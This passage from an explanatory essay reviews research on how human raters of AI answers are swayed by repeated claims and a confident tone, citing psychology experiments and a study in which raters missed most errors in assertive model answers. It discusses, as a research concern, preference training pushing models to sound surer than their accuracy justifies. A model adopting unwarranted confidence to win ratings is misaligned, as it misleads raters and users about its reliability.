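### Where do raters meet the same claim twice?

A long answer may make a claim in its introduction and again in its summary. The rater doesn't have to judge the claim on first reading, much like the participants who only read their statements, who showed the largest effect. But the experiments used separate sentences with others in between, and a reader may well notice that an answer repeats itself. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were supposed to mark repetition as an error. The experiments therefore match this case only partly, and the answer could lose more for repetition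 than it gains in apparent truth.

Two answers to the same question often make the same claim in different words, and laboratory evidence suggests that repetition makes a claim seem truer even when the wording changes. The effect also appears when people judge truth immediately after the first list of claims, so the short interval between reading two answers should not prevent it. If a rater marks errors in one answer before reading the other, that first judgment of truth may protect her on subjects she knows.

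Repetition within a pair may still do little harm to preference data, because the reward model's formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If a shared false claim seems truer in both answers, both scores rise and the choice stays the same. The harm would fall on error marks and on scores for single answers. The exception is when the rater forms her opinion of one answer before reading the other, because repetition then makes the claim seem truer only in the second answer. Showing the answers in random order would spread this effect evenly, but the effect would still add noise to individual choices.

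Ranking several answers to one prompt is riskier. Suppose three of four answers give 1684 as the date of the Peace of Westphalia and the fourth gives the correct date, 1648. The rater reads the wrong date three times and the right one once, so repetition favours the wrong answers. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 in another. The more often people saw a statement, the truer they judged it to be.

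However, a rater who believes the majority may be reasoning well. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that giving repeated statements more credence improves accuracy when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. This could apply to a language model's answers. In an invented example, a model gives the right date 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random from ten wrong dates, so each wrong date comes up 3% of the time. Two answers will agree on the right date 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and on the same wrong date 0.9% of the time (10 × 0.03 × 0.03), so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time.

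If the model instead makes the same mistake every time on 30% of questions and is always right on the rest, its answers to any one question always agree, and their agreement gives the rater no reason to raise her estimate above 70%. She usually can't tell which kind of model she is dealing with. So if raters in an experiment preferred the date that most answers gave, that alone would not show that repetition had made it feel true, since they might have counted the answers and inferred that the most common date was probably right.

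Claims can also recur across a batch of work. A rater may pass "Antibiotics cure the flu" in one answer on Monday and see it again in a different answer the following week. Of the situations described here, this is the most like Hasher and colleagues' experiment. Many other statements come between the two encounters, and enough time may pass for the protection that comes from judging truth to wear off. The repeated claim may also appear in only one of the two answers she is comparing, so any gain in apparent truth could change her choice. If she finishes the batch in one sitting, the protection should mostly hold for subjects she knows.

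These are extrapolations from experiments on short statements. The materials that Ye and colleagues list from past studies include trivia, headlines, conspiracy theories, political claims, advertisements and meaningless sentences, but not text by language models. A direct test on raters would not be hard to design. Researchers could put the same false claim in an answer that every rater sees, show half of the raters the claim in an earlier answer, and compare how often each half marks it as an error. They would have to analyse raters who know the subject separately from those who don't, and vary the delay between the two answers.

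### Tests on language models

Researchers have also tested language models for the effect. Griffin and colleagues ran the experiment described above on OpenAI's GPT-3, simulating 1,000 participants. The first prompt asked for ratings of 32 statements, and the second listed those ratings and asked for 32 more. GPT-3 rated repeated statements as truer, with an offset of 0.54, about twice that of the human participants. As with people, the gain disappeared when the first prompt had also asked about truth, and ratings of the other three qualities did not rise.

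*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) repeated the test on four newer, fairly small models in a simulated social media feed. Each model played a user who saw five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in all five. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The researchers wanted to distinguish the illusory truth effect from the mere exposure effect, in which familiarity raises ratings of all kinds. The table shows how much higher or lower each model rated repeated statements than new ones.

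| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues classify Gemma's result as an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most, and Qwen's as mere exposure. But Gemma's importance and sentiment ratings rose well over half as much as its truth ratings, so much of its gain wasn't specific to truth. The other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statement itself.

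Neither study provides direct evidence about human raters. For a language model, an earlier encounter is text that is still in its prompt, and Griffin and colleagues' second prompt also listed the earlier ratings. A person has to remember the claim, or at least find it easier to read, after minutes or weeks of doing other things. GPT-3 may have matched people because it learned from human writing how they tend to answer, without anything like ease of processing. The four newer models also behaved differently from one another, and finding out which of them resembles human raters would require running the experiment on human raters. The results are more relevant to automated judges, the language models that developers use to rate answers in place of people.

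## Why do people believe confident speakers, and when is that a mistake?

Taking a sure tone as a sign of knowledge is often sensible, because people who know more about a subject tend to sound surer about it. It becomes a mistake when a speaker sounds sure without knowing and the listener can't check, or doesn't try.

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between a Thai restaurant and a pasta place. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred the Thai one. Ben knows nothing about either, and both friends would rather eat at the worse restaurant than fail to agree and miss the meal. Ava will probably state her preference more firmly than Ben. Ben does well to go along with Ava, even if she never mentions her sister.

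Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 as a mathematical model. According to Pulford and colleagues, it assumes that two people have common interests, so that one outcome is best for both, but hold information of different reliability. It also assumes that people are surer when their information is better, and that a social norm leads them to express confidence in proportion to how sure they are. Thomas and McFadyen showed that listeners who defer to confidence under these conditions reach the best outcome for both. They thought the heuristic most useful when people can't easily put their information into words.

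A simplified case, which is not Thomas and McFadyen's own proof, shows why deferring works. Suppose that one of two options is better and that each is equally likely to be the better one. Ava's evidence makes her *a* sure of the first option, and Ben's separate evidence makes him *b* sure of the second. The probability that Ava is right, given both pieces of evidence, is

$$P(\text{Ava is right}) = \frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + (1-a)b}$$

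When two people disagree, the more confident one is more likely to be right if their confidence is accurate and their evidence is independent. If Ava is 80% sure of one option and Ben is 60% sure of the other, Ava is right with a probability of about 73%, so they can choose well by comparing how sure they are. But if Ben habitually exaggerates and claims to be 90% sure on the evidence that justifies only 60%, they will choose his option, which has about a 27% chance of being the better one.

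Common interests matter because they remove the motive to exaggerate. Pulford and colleagues contrast the friends with a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car is good for five more years. The dealer may well know more about the car than the customer, but the customer has little reason to trust the confident tone because the dealer profits from the sale whether or not the promise is true.

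### Confidence that reflects knowledge

Earlier experiments had mostly tested whether confidence persuades. Pulford and colleagues wanted to test the whole chain, from better knowledge to more confidence to more persuasion. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture of the suspect, like those police make from a witness's description. One partner's picture closely resembled the right face, and the other's resembled none of the nine faces. The partners could talk but could not show each other their pictures. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

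The partner with the better picture persuaded the other on 61% of trials, and the partner with the worse picture did so on 32%. In a pilot study, people who had only the poor pictures chose the right face 7% of the time. Students with the same pictures chose it 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. But people with good pictures did somewhat worse after a discussion, choosing the right face 66% of the time, compared with 73% on their own.

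The second experiment used an easier task, in which 82 students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. The better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. The third experiment repeated this with 78 students, some of whom talked face to face while others typed messages from separate rooms. The better-informed partner prevailed on 85% of trials and the other on 10%, and how the partners communicated made no significant difference. So the effect doesn't depend on a voice or a face, which matters for raters because they have only text.

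However, Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence and let confidence follow from it, so confidence may not have been the only thing that persuaded partners. Students comparing faces could describe ears and hairstyles. Students comparing shapes had little to describe, but those with good evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and students who suggested answers first more often also persuaded their partners more often. The students who typed messages seldom discussed how sure they were. Their partners may have taken a quick answer as a sign of confidence.

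In the third experiment, students with poor evidence persuaded their partners more often if they scored high on dominance and low on openness. Personality made no such difference when the evidence was good. Pulford and colleagues see this as a case in which a less informed person can prevail over a better informed one.

They also expect confidence to matter less when people can give reasons. They cite work by Trouche and colleagues in which a person who knew the correct answer could convince others by argument without sounding very sure. By that reasoning, a rater who can follow each step of a proof should rely less on tone than a rater who reads a date stated without evidence.

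### Confidence that exceeds knowledge

To find out whether people trust unjustified confidence, researchers have to vary a speaker's confidence and knowledge separately. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments that did this. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks he gave a 75% chance of rising rose about 75% of the time. The other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments.

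Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) describe the design in more detail in *Cheap talk and credibility*. The two advisers always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, and both were right about 18 of 24 stocks. The overconfident adviser added 15 percentage points to the other's confidence in each prediction, so if the other gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80%. *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a Wake Forest University press release about the research, reports that two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

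In the second and third experiments, Price and Stone found that the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed to students. In the third, it also affected how many correct forecasts students thought each adviser had made, although the numbers were equal. Students were more likely to prefer an adviser they thought knew more or had made more correct forecasts. Price and Stone concluded that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

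Another possible explanation for the preference is that extreme forecasts are easier to tell apart, and an extreme forecaster can look more accurate on most individual trials. Sah and colleagues trace this explanation to Keren and Teigen, and Price and Stone themselves considered it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adviser always says 75%, another always says 90%, and both are right about 18 of 24 stocks. On those 18, the first is off by 25 points and the second by 10. On the other six, the first is off by 75 and the second by 90. The first adviser's average miss is 37.5 points and the second's is 30, so a student who looked only at the distances would prefer the second. But the second is the worse guide to risk, because what he calls 90% likely happens only 75% of the time.

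This could explain why students preferred the overconfident adviser even though they saw how the stocks had done. It doesn't explain as well why they credited him with more correct forecasts, unless they counted a bolder forecast as more correct.

People who think carefully may also favor overconfident speakers. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, tended to have a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to allow certainty. Enjoying thought and being reflective are different traits, so both results may be right. In the second paper, advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied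 from one forecast to the next, even if their average confidence was lower.

### When an error exposes a confident speaker

Confidence can work against a speaker who turns out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the first experiment, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness either was absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness made a mistake, saying that a thief had left the victim's room 90 minutes earlier than the victim said.

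Students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one when neither had made a mistake, but less credible when both had. An uncertain witness who had been wrong was as likely to bring about a guilty verdict as a confident one who had made no mistake. Only about a dozen students read each version, so the exact figures would not mean much, but a second experiment with 103 participants produced the same reversal. They read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one, and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they believed the uncertain one more.

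MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, propose that people believe confident speakers because they presume that a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy until they get evidence against it. Once listeners can compare her confidence with her accuracy, they judge her by how well the two match.

Comparing a speaker's confidence with their past accuracy takes effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which adults took calibration into account and children of five and six did not. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes two witnesses who had each been right once and wrong once. One had been sure both times, and the other had been sure only when she was right. Both then testified again, confidently. Adults believed the witness who had been sure only when she was right, but adults with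 extra demands on their attention believed the one who had always been sure, as the children did.

Listeners can also discount confidence before they catch any mistake. Lebensfeld, in a thesis on eyewitness evidence, describes findings that people who learn a witness had a poor view lose more faith in a very confident witness than in a moderately confident one. Distrusting every confident witness would also be a mistake. According to *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a witness's confidence in an identification predicts accuracy fairly well under good conditions. According to the same review, confidence seems to have a modest effect on whether people believe a witness.

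### When checking is impossible or costs something

Mock jurors in these experiments learned about the mistakes without having to look for them. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when people have to find the mistakes themselves. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They then received an adviser's estimate and stated confidence, and could revise their own estimate. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unsure ones 30%. Accurate advisers were always right and inaccurate ones were always wrong by 20 to 40 pounds, regardless of how confident they sounded.

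Sah and colleagues measured the adviser's influence by how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of the 20 pounds, an influence of 0.75.

In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Accurate advisers had an average influence of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, while the advisers' confidence made no significant difference. Credibility ratings followed the courtroom pattern. The confident adviser was rated lower than the unsure one when both were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84) and somewhat higher when both were accurate (4.00 against 3.67).

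The second study randomly divided 377 people into three groups. One group learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and another never did. The third could buy this information for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

| Feedback about the adviser | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unsure advisers | Did accurate advisers have more influence? |
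|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) | Yes, 0.82 against 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | No, 0.77 against 0.79 |
| One lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | No significant difference |

Without feedback, people almost entirely adopted the confident adviser's estimates, whether he was right or wrong. They rated a confident, accurate adviser as less credible when they had no feedback (3.54) than when they knew he had been right (4.41), but he influenced them about equally in both cases. Asking people how much they trust a source may therefore understate how much it influences them.

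Confidence also discouraged checking. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one, regardless of the adviser's accuracy. Confident advisers had about twice the influence of unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42) among people who never bought feedback, but no more influence among those who did. The buyers may have been more careful to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that the feedback protected them.

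### Do raters get the same corrections?

None of these experiments involved raters or text from a language model, so applying them to rating is an inference. The conditions that corrected people's trust seem mostly absent from rating.

Raters seldom learn whether an answer they approved was right. When they don't know the subject, they are in much the same position as the participants in Sah and colleagues' study who got no feedback, and who followed confident advisers whether or not the advisers were accurate. A rater who can look things up is closer to the group that could buy feedback, except that she spends time to get it. If she behaves as that group did, she will check the confident-sounding answers least, so their errors will be the most likely to get through.

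A model also doesn't lose credibility when it makes a confident error. Tenney and colleagues' witnesses and Sah and colleagues' advisers did, because people could connect a mistake to the person who made it. A rater may see answers from several models without knowing which model wrote which, so an error she catches in one answer can't lower her trust in the next answer from the same model. If she misses the error and prefers the answer, training on her choice will favour such answers. Projects that tell raters how they did on questions with known answers restore some of the missing feedback.

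The assumption of common interests is doubtful too. Engineers train a model to get high scores, so its position is like that of an adviser whose pay depends on people taking his advice, even if the model doesn't want anything. Car buyers are wary of a dealer because they know what he stands to gain, but a rater may see no such reason to be wary of a chatbot. Quick answers helped Pulford and colleagues' students recognise a better-informed partner, but they don't help a rater judge a chatbot, which normally answers at once whether or not it has good grounds.

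Raters may resist confidence better than the people in these experiments, for two reasons. Raters are told to look for faults, and the students were not. Pulford and colleagues also cite research in which people tended to push away from advice they received before forming a view, but move towards advice they received afterwards. Raters usually read an answer before they have a view of their own, so they may push away from it too.

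A rater can still correct misplaced trust within a single answer. If she notices that a confident answer gets a date wrong, the courtroom experiments suggest that she will distrust the rest of it more than if the answer had been hesitant about the date. But she has to know the date or look it up, so this protects her least on unfamiliar subjects.

A rater comparing two contradictory answers is in a similar position to the 103 participants who read conflicting accounts of the accident. They believed the confident witness until someone told them about the mistake. A rater usually has to find any mistake herself, and a long batch of answers may leave her with as little attention to spare as the adults under cognitive load.

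## Do raters miss more errors when a model sounds sure?

In the main experiment on this question, raters marked fewer factual errors in answers that sounded sure, although the researchers' own check suggested that those answers contained more. The experiment was the second half of a study that Hosking and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. It is direct evidence that raters miss errors in confident text, but the experiment changed more than tone, so it is harder to say how much of the difference tone caused.

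### Hidden instructions

Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 answers from five models, again asking for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They added an extra instruction to some requests, which raters never saw. One was to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if very knowledgeable. Another was to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if the topic were unfamiliar. A third was to use short words suitable for a child, and a fourth was to use long words and technical terms. The baseline requests had no extra instruction.

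One group of crowdworkers marked seven kinds of error in the answers, a second group scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The third group's ratings showed that the instructions had worked.

The instructions could also have changed how many mistakes the models made, so the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves and used their marks as the estimate of the truth. They left refusals out of the main analysis because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

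### How many wrong answers did raters miss?

The table compares how often raters and researchers judged an answer factually wrong. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by raters | Marked wrong by researchers | Wrong answers missed by raters, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
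| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

If raters mark a share *m* of the answers and a share *e* is really wrong, the raters can have caught at most *m/e* of the wrong ones. Therefore

$$\text{share missed} \geq 1 - \frac{m}{e}$$

Out of 1,000 assertive answers, 246 would be wrong and raters would mark 22 as wrong. Even if all 22 were wrong, raters would have missed the other 224, or 91% of the wrong answers. The real share is probably higher, since raters must have marked some correct answers too.

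This calculation assumes that the two percentages describe the same answers, which is only roughly true because raters judged about 300 answers under each instruction and the researchers checked about 60 of those. The researchers' percentages correspond to 6 wrong answers out of 48 for the cautious instruction (95% confidence interval 6% to 25%), 12 out of 59 at baseline (12% to 32%) and 14 out of 57 for the assertive instruction (15% to 37%). The intervals for the true error rates are wide because the samples are small.

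Putting the ends of those intervals into the formula shows which results are solid. Raters missed at least 86% of the wrong assertive answers even if the true error rate was at the bottom of its range, and at least 64% at baseline. For cautious answers the minimum could be anywhere from zero to 71%, so the figure of 43% is not much better than a guess. (The raters' own percentages are uncertain too, as 2.2% of 300 answers is only six or seven.)

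Raters marked errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones.

Raters also missed most wrong answers at baseline, when nobody had asked the model to sound sure. So asking it to sound sure seems to have made an existing problem worse, and can't be the main reason raters miss errors. The baseline answers may already have sounded fairly sure, though.

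All the raters' percentages come from a vote. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had four people mark each answer and kept the most common mark, counting a tie as half. The second experiment used a similar set-up. If only one of the four raters notices an error, the vote doesn't record it. If each rater had an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, the vote would record only 22% of errors. The 79% missed at baseline could therefore mean that individual raters missed about 70%, which is still high.

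### Did raters have time to check?

The instructions told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues paid 60p for marking errors in a pair of answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour. The median pair therefore took less than 2.8 minutes:

$$\frac{0.60}{13} \times 60 \approx 2.8$$

In that time a rater had to read the request, which for a summary included a whole news article, read two responses, answer seven questions about each, and score the quality of both. This left little time to look anything up. Raters who scored only quality or tone earned 30p per pair, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair.

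But raters also missed errors that they could have found using only the request and the answer. An answer counted as inconsistent if it misrepresented the request, for example by changing a fact from the article it was summarising. Raters marked 2.6% of assertive answers as inconsistent and the researchers marked 19.3%, so raters missed at least 87% of the inconsistent answers. The same calculation gives 67% at baseline and 42% for cautious answers, a similar pattern to the one for factual errors. Finding these errors takes time because the rater has to go back to the article, but it doesn't require knowing the subject.

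Repetition should be even easier to spot, because anyone who reads the whole answer can see it. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of assertive answers, while raters marked it in 1.2%. At baseline the figures were closer, at 5.1% and 3.2%. These results make it less likely that raters mark an answer down whenever it repeats a claim, a possibility that was one reason to doubt that the illusory truth effect would work within a single answer.

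Tone didn't significantly affect how often raters marked contradictions, irrelevant material or bad formatting.

### Complex wording

Raters marked factual errors in 5.1% of simple answers and 4.4% of complex ones, which was not a significant difference. The researchers found errors in 15 of 60 simple answers and 11 of 59 complex ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Raters missed at least three quarters of the wrong answers in both groups.

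The study gave little support to either the simple fluency account, which predicts that raters prefer simple wording, or the idea that long words suggest expertise. In a blog post about the study, *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, Hosking (2024) concluded that complexity doesn't seem to bias raters.

The experiment can't show whether processing fluency affects judgments of fact. It varied the complexity of the answers, which probably affects fluency, and found no effect on those judgments. But the simple answers also sounded less assertive, so ease of reading could have made raters more accepting while the weaker tone made them less accepting, cancelling the effect. The experiment also didn't measure how easy the answers felt to read. Complex wording did seem to hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2% of complex answers and raters in 3.2%.

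Tone also mattered more than language quality when language models reviewed scientific papers. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), rewriting a paper to sound more confident changed the models' preferences a lot, while making its English more or less proficient changed them only slightly.

### Was it the tone?

The researchers who decided which answers were wrong had also predicted that raters would trust assertive answers. Hosking acknowledges that they had a "vested interest" in the study and says this is why they checked so carefully. But a checker who expects errors in assertive answers may look harder for them, and even if the researchers hid the instructions from themselves while checking, the tone would have been obvious from the text. They published no figure for how often they agreed with one another. Such a bias can't explain why the raters' marks fell as the tone became surer, but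 it could have inflated the gap between raters and researchers.

A larger problem is that the instructions changed what the answers said. Hosking and colleagues print several answers to a request for a sloe gin recipe. Under the cautious instruction, Command 52B, a model from the company Cohere, wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe with half a cup of sloes to a litre of gin. At baseline, it gave a different recipe with 500 grams of sloes, cinnamon and cloves, and described sloes as prune plums, which are another fruit. A rater who marked more errors in one answer than in another would be judging different claims, some of them harder to check.

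The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer factual claims, which Hosking and colleagues give as the reason they contained fewer errors. Fewer claims are easier to check in under three minutes, so raters might catch a larger share of the errors in cautious answers even if they ignored tone.

Raters may also have marked nonexistent errors in cautious answers. Evasive answers are annoying, and the decoys in the first experiment showed that raters who think badly of an answer tend to mark it as less factual. If that happened here, part of the 7.1% would reflect disapproval. The study can't separate raters who find more errors from raters who are readier to mark them.

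The researchers' measure of tone has a further problem. Raters answered the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" under the heading of persuasiveness. People tend to believe a persuasive answer, so it isn't surprising if they also find fewer faults in it. This weakens a second analysis, in which Hosking and colleagues sorted answers by rated assertiveness and found that raters marked fewer errors in the more assertive ones. It doesn't affect the table above, because the table sorts answers by instruction.

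Tone is still a plausible cause of at least part of the difference. The psychology experiments in the previous section give reason to expect this effect, and it would explain why raters overlooked errors that were visible on the page when answers were assertive.

### Quality scores and training

Rated assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, so either score accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. Rated complexity had a correlation of 0.53 with quality. The assertiveness figure doesn't show that raters rewarded a sure tone, since answers may sound more assertive because they are good. The wording of the question probably raised the figure too. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, while assertive and complex ones scored slightly above baseline. Whether raters prefer confident answers or only dislike hedged ones is a separate question.

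Raters gave higher scores to longer answers until repetition became a problem, so length could explain some of the cautious answers' low scores.

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether looking for errors changes how people score quality. Some people marked errors in each answer and then gave it an overall score. Their scores correlated more strongly with the error marks than did the scores of people who had never seen the list of errors. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that the list put the errors in raters' minds. The correlation could also be stronger because the same people gave the marks and the scores, so anyone who disliked an answer could lower its score and also mark more errors. Priming might be useful if it makes raters weigh errors more heavily, though it can't help with errors they don't notice.

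If raters miss errors in assertive answers, training on their preferences could make models more assertive. The study's evidence for this is slight. Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B when their answers had the same quality score. Command was also trained on preference scores, but through ordinary fine-tuning instead of RLHF. The models also differed in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training method. All three researchers had worked at Cohere, whose model was the "humble" one. Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary, and Hosking asked for more targeted research on whether training amplifies the bias.

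### Newer models and other raters

The five models were Llama 2 13B Chat, Falcon 40B Instruct, MPT 30B Instruct and two sizes of Command, all from 2023 or earlier and long superseded. Current models probably make fewer mistakes on such simple requests, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with newer models, but later studies test parts of it.

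Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to explain whether political statements were true, then had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation to be more and less assertive. A cross-section of 467 Americans rated the explanations' assertiveness from 0 to 10, and rated the more assertive versions higher, as intended. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.145 with the model's own certainty about its verdict. So a prompt can change how assertive a newer model sounds, and its tone is a poor guide to how certain it is. The study didn't test whether people believed the assertive versions more.

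Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closer to changing tone alone. They recruited 800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each one an image of a social situation with a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The researchers had inserted an error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail) into most of the reasoning. They changed the tone by swapping in words such as "might" and "perhaps", or "definitely" and "without doubt". The versions differed in length by an average of only 1.5 tokens (words or pieces of words). Participants then answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, much the same task that Hosking and colleagues gave their raters.

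Park and colleagues' participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. The effect of tone was significant but fairly small. Error reports fell by about a fifth from hedged to confident wording, whereas factual error marks in Hosking and colleagues' experiment fell by more than two thirds from cautious to assertive answers. Perhaps much of that larger drop came from differences in content and length, which Park and colleagues kept nearly constant. Their participants also had more time, with a median of 6.8 minutes for a single item.

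The percentages that Park and colleagues give for each tone average 46%, and they seem to include reasoning with no errors. Participants reported errors in 15.5% of the sound reasoning, 39.4% of the cases with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. These four figures average 48%, which is close to 46%, but the average without the sound reasoning is 58%. Some of the drop under confident wording could therefore be a drop in false alarms, which would be an improvement. But Park and colleagues also report that the drop was largest for missing steps, so confident wording did lead participants to miss some real errors.

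Confident wording didn't make participants agree more with the verdict or report more trust in the model. This differs from the earlier study, which linked assertiveness to quality scores, and suggests that people can overlook errors in confident text without liking the text any better. Participants also reported errors in 27% of sound reasoning when its verdict went against the benchmark's label, but in only 4% when it matched. They seem to have treated a verdict they disagreed with as a flaw in the reasoning, much as raters marked down the decoys. However, moral judgments about images are very different from recipes and news summaries, and moral disagreement may affect people's judgment more than disagreement about a date.

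How far the 2023 results apply also depends on how recent models make mistakes. In tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge, but only 2.1% were assertive, the tone that Hosking and colleagues requested. The baseline answers in the 2023 study are therefore probably a better guide than the assertive ones to what raters face now, and raters missed at least 79% of the wrong baseline answers. Hedges in the 2026 tests did carry some information, as hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%.

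Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated raters would reduce the problem. Specialists should at least recognise more false claims without looking them up. But no experiment seems to have varied a model's tone and had specialists mark its errors.

The closest evidence comes from doctors who used a model's advice, and it concerns citations rather than a confident tone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time if it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it came with one. The physicians themselves judged whether a cited source supported the answer, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been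 more plausible. Still, they accepted a good deal of wrong advice in their own field despite their training.

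## Do raters reward confidence or punish doubt?

Hosking and colleagues' raters gave cautious answers the lowest quality scores and assertive answers scores only slightly above the baseline. This pattern could arise because raters like a sure tone or merely because they dislike hedging. A model trained on their choices should learn to make overconfident claims if raters like a sure tone, but to stop expressing doubt if they dislike hedging.

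To tell whether raters reward confidence or punish doubt, a study needs to compare strengtheners ("I'm certain it's"), plain statements, and weakeners ("I'm not sure, maybe it's"). If raters reward confidence, they should choose strengtheners over plain statements, and plain statements over weakeners. If they only punish doubt, they should choose strengtheners and plain statements about equally often, and weakeners less often than either.

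### What raters chose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for these kinds of wording: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Summarize with Feedback, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. The open-source project OpenAssistant had trained a reward model on all four. The researchers expected strengtheners to be more common in the texts that raters chose, but found the opposite.

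| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The differences are small. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 45 chosen texts and 50 rejected ones would contain a weakener.

When Zhou and colleagues compared the kinds of wording directly, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose weakened texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or ratios, but either way raters chose plain texts only about 52% to 55% of the time.

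Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives a more common account, in which raters reward confidence and penalise doubt. The data support only the claim that they penalise doubt.

In its simple form, the confidence heuristic is that people believe a speaker more the surer she sounds. If raters prefer what they believe, they should have preferred strengthened texts to plain ones, but they preferred the plain ones. A modified form could still be true, in which readers already take a plain statement as confident. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, chatbot users relied on plain statements about as often as on strengthened ones. Under the modified form, a strengthener would add little, and might even make a reader wonder why the writer needed to insist. A weakener would still count against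 an answer because it admits that the writer may be wrong.

Even this version doesn't fit perfectly. Plain texts beat strengthened and weakened texts by the same margin, so one would expect the two to tie, but the strengthened texts won. The comparisons involve different pairs of texts, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the mismatch may mean nothing. It could also mean that raters prefer answers that don't mention certainty at all, and also dislike doubt.

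### How far to trust the counts

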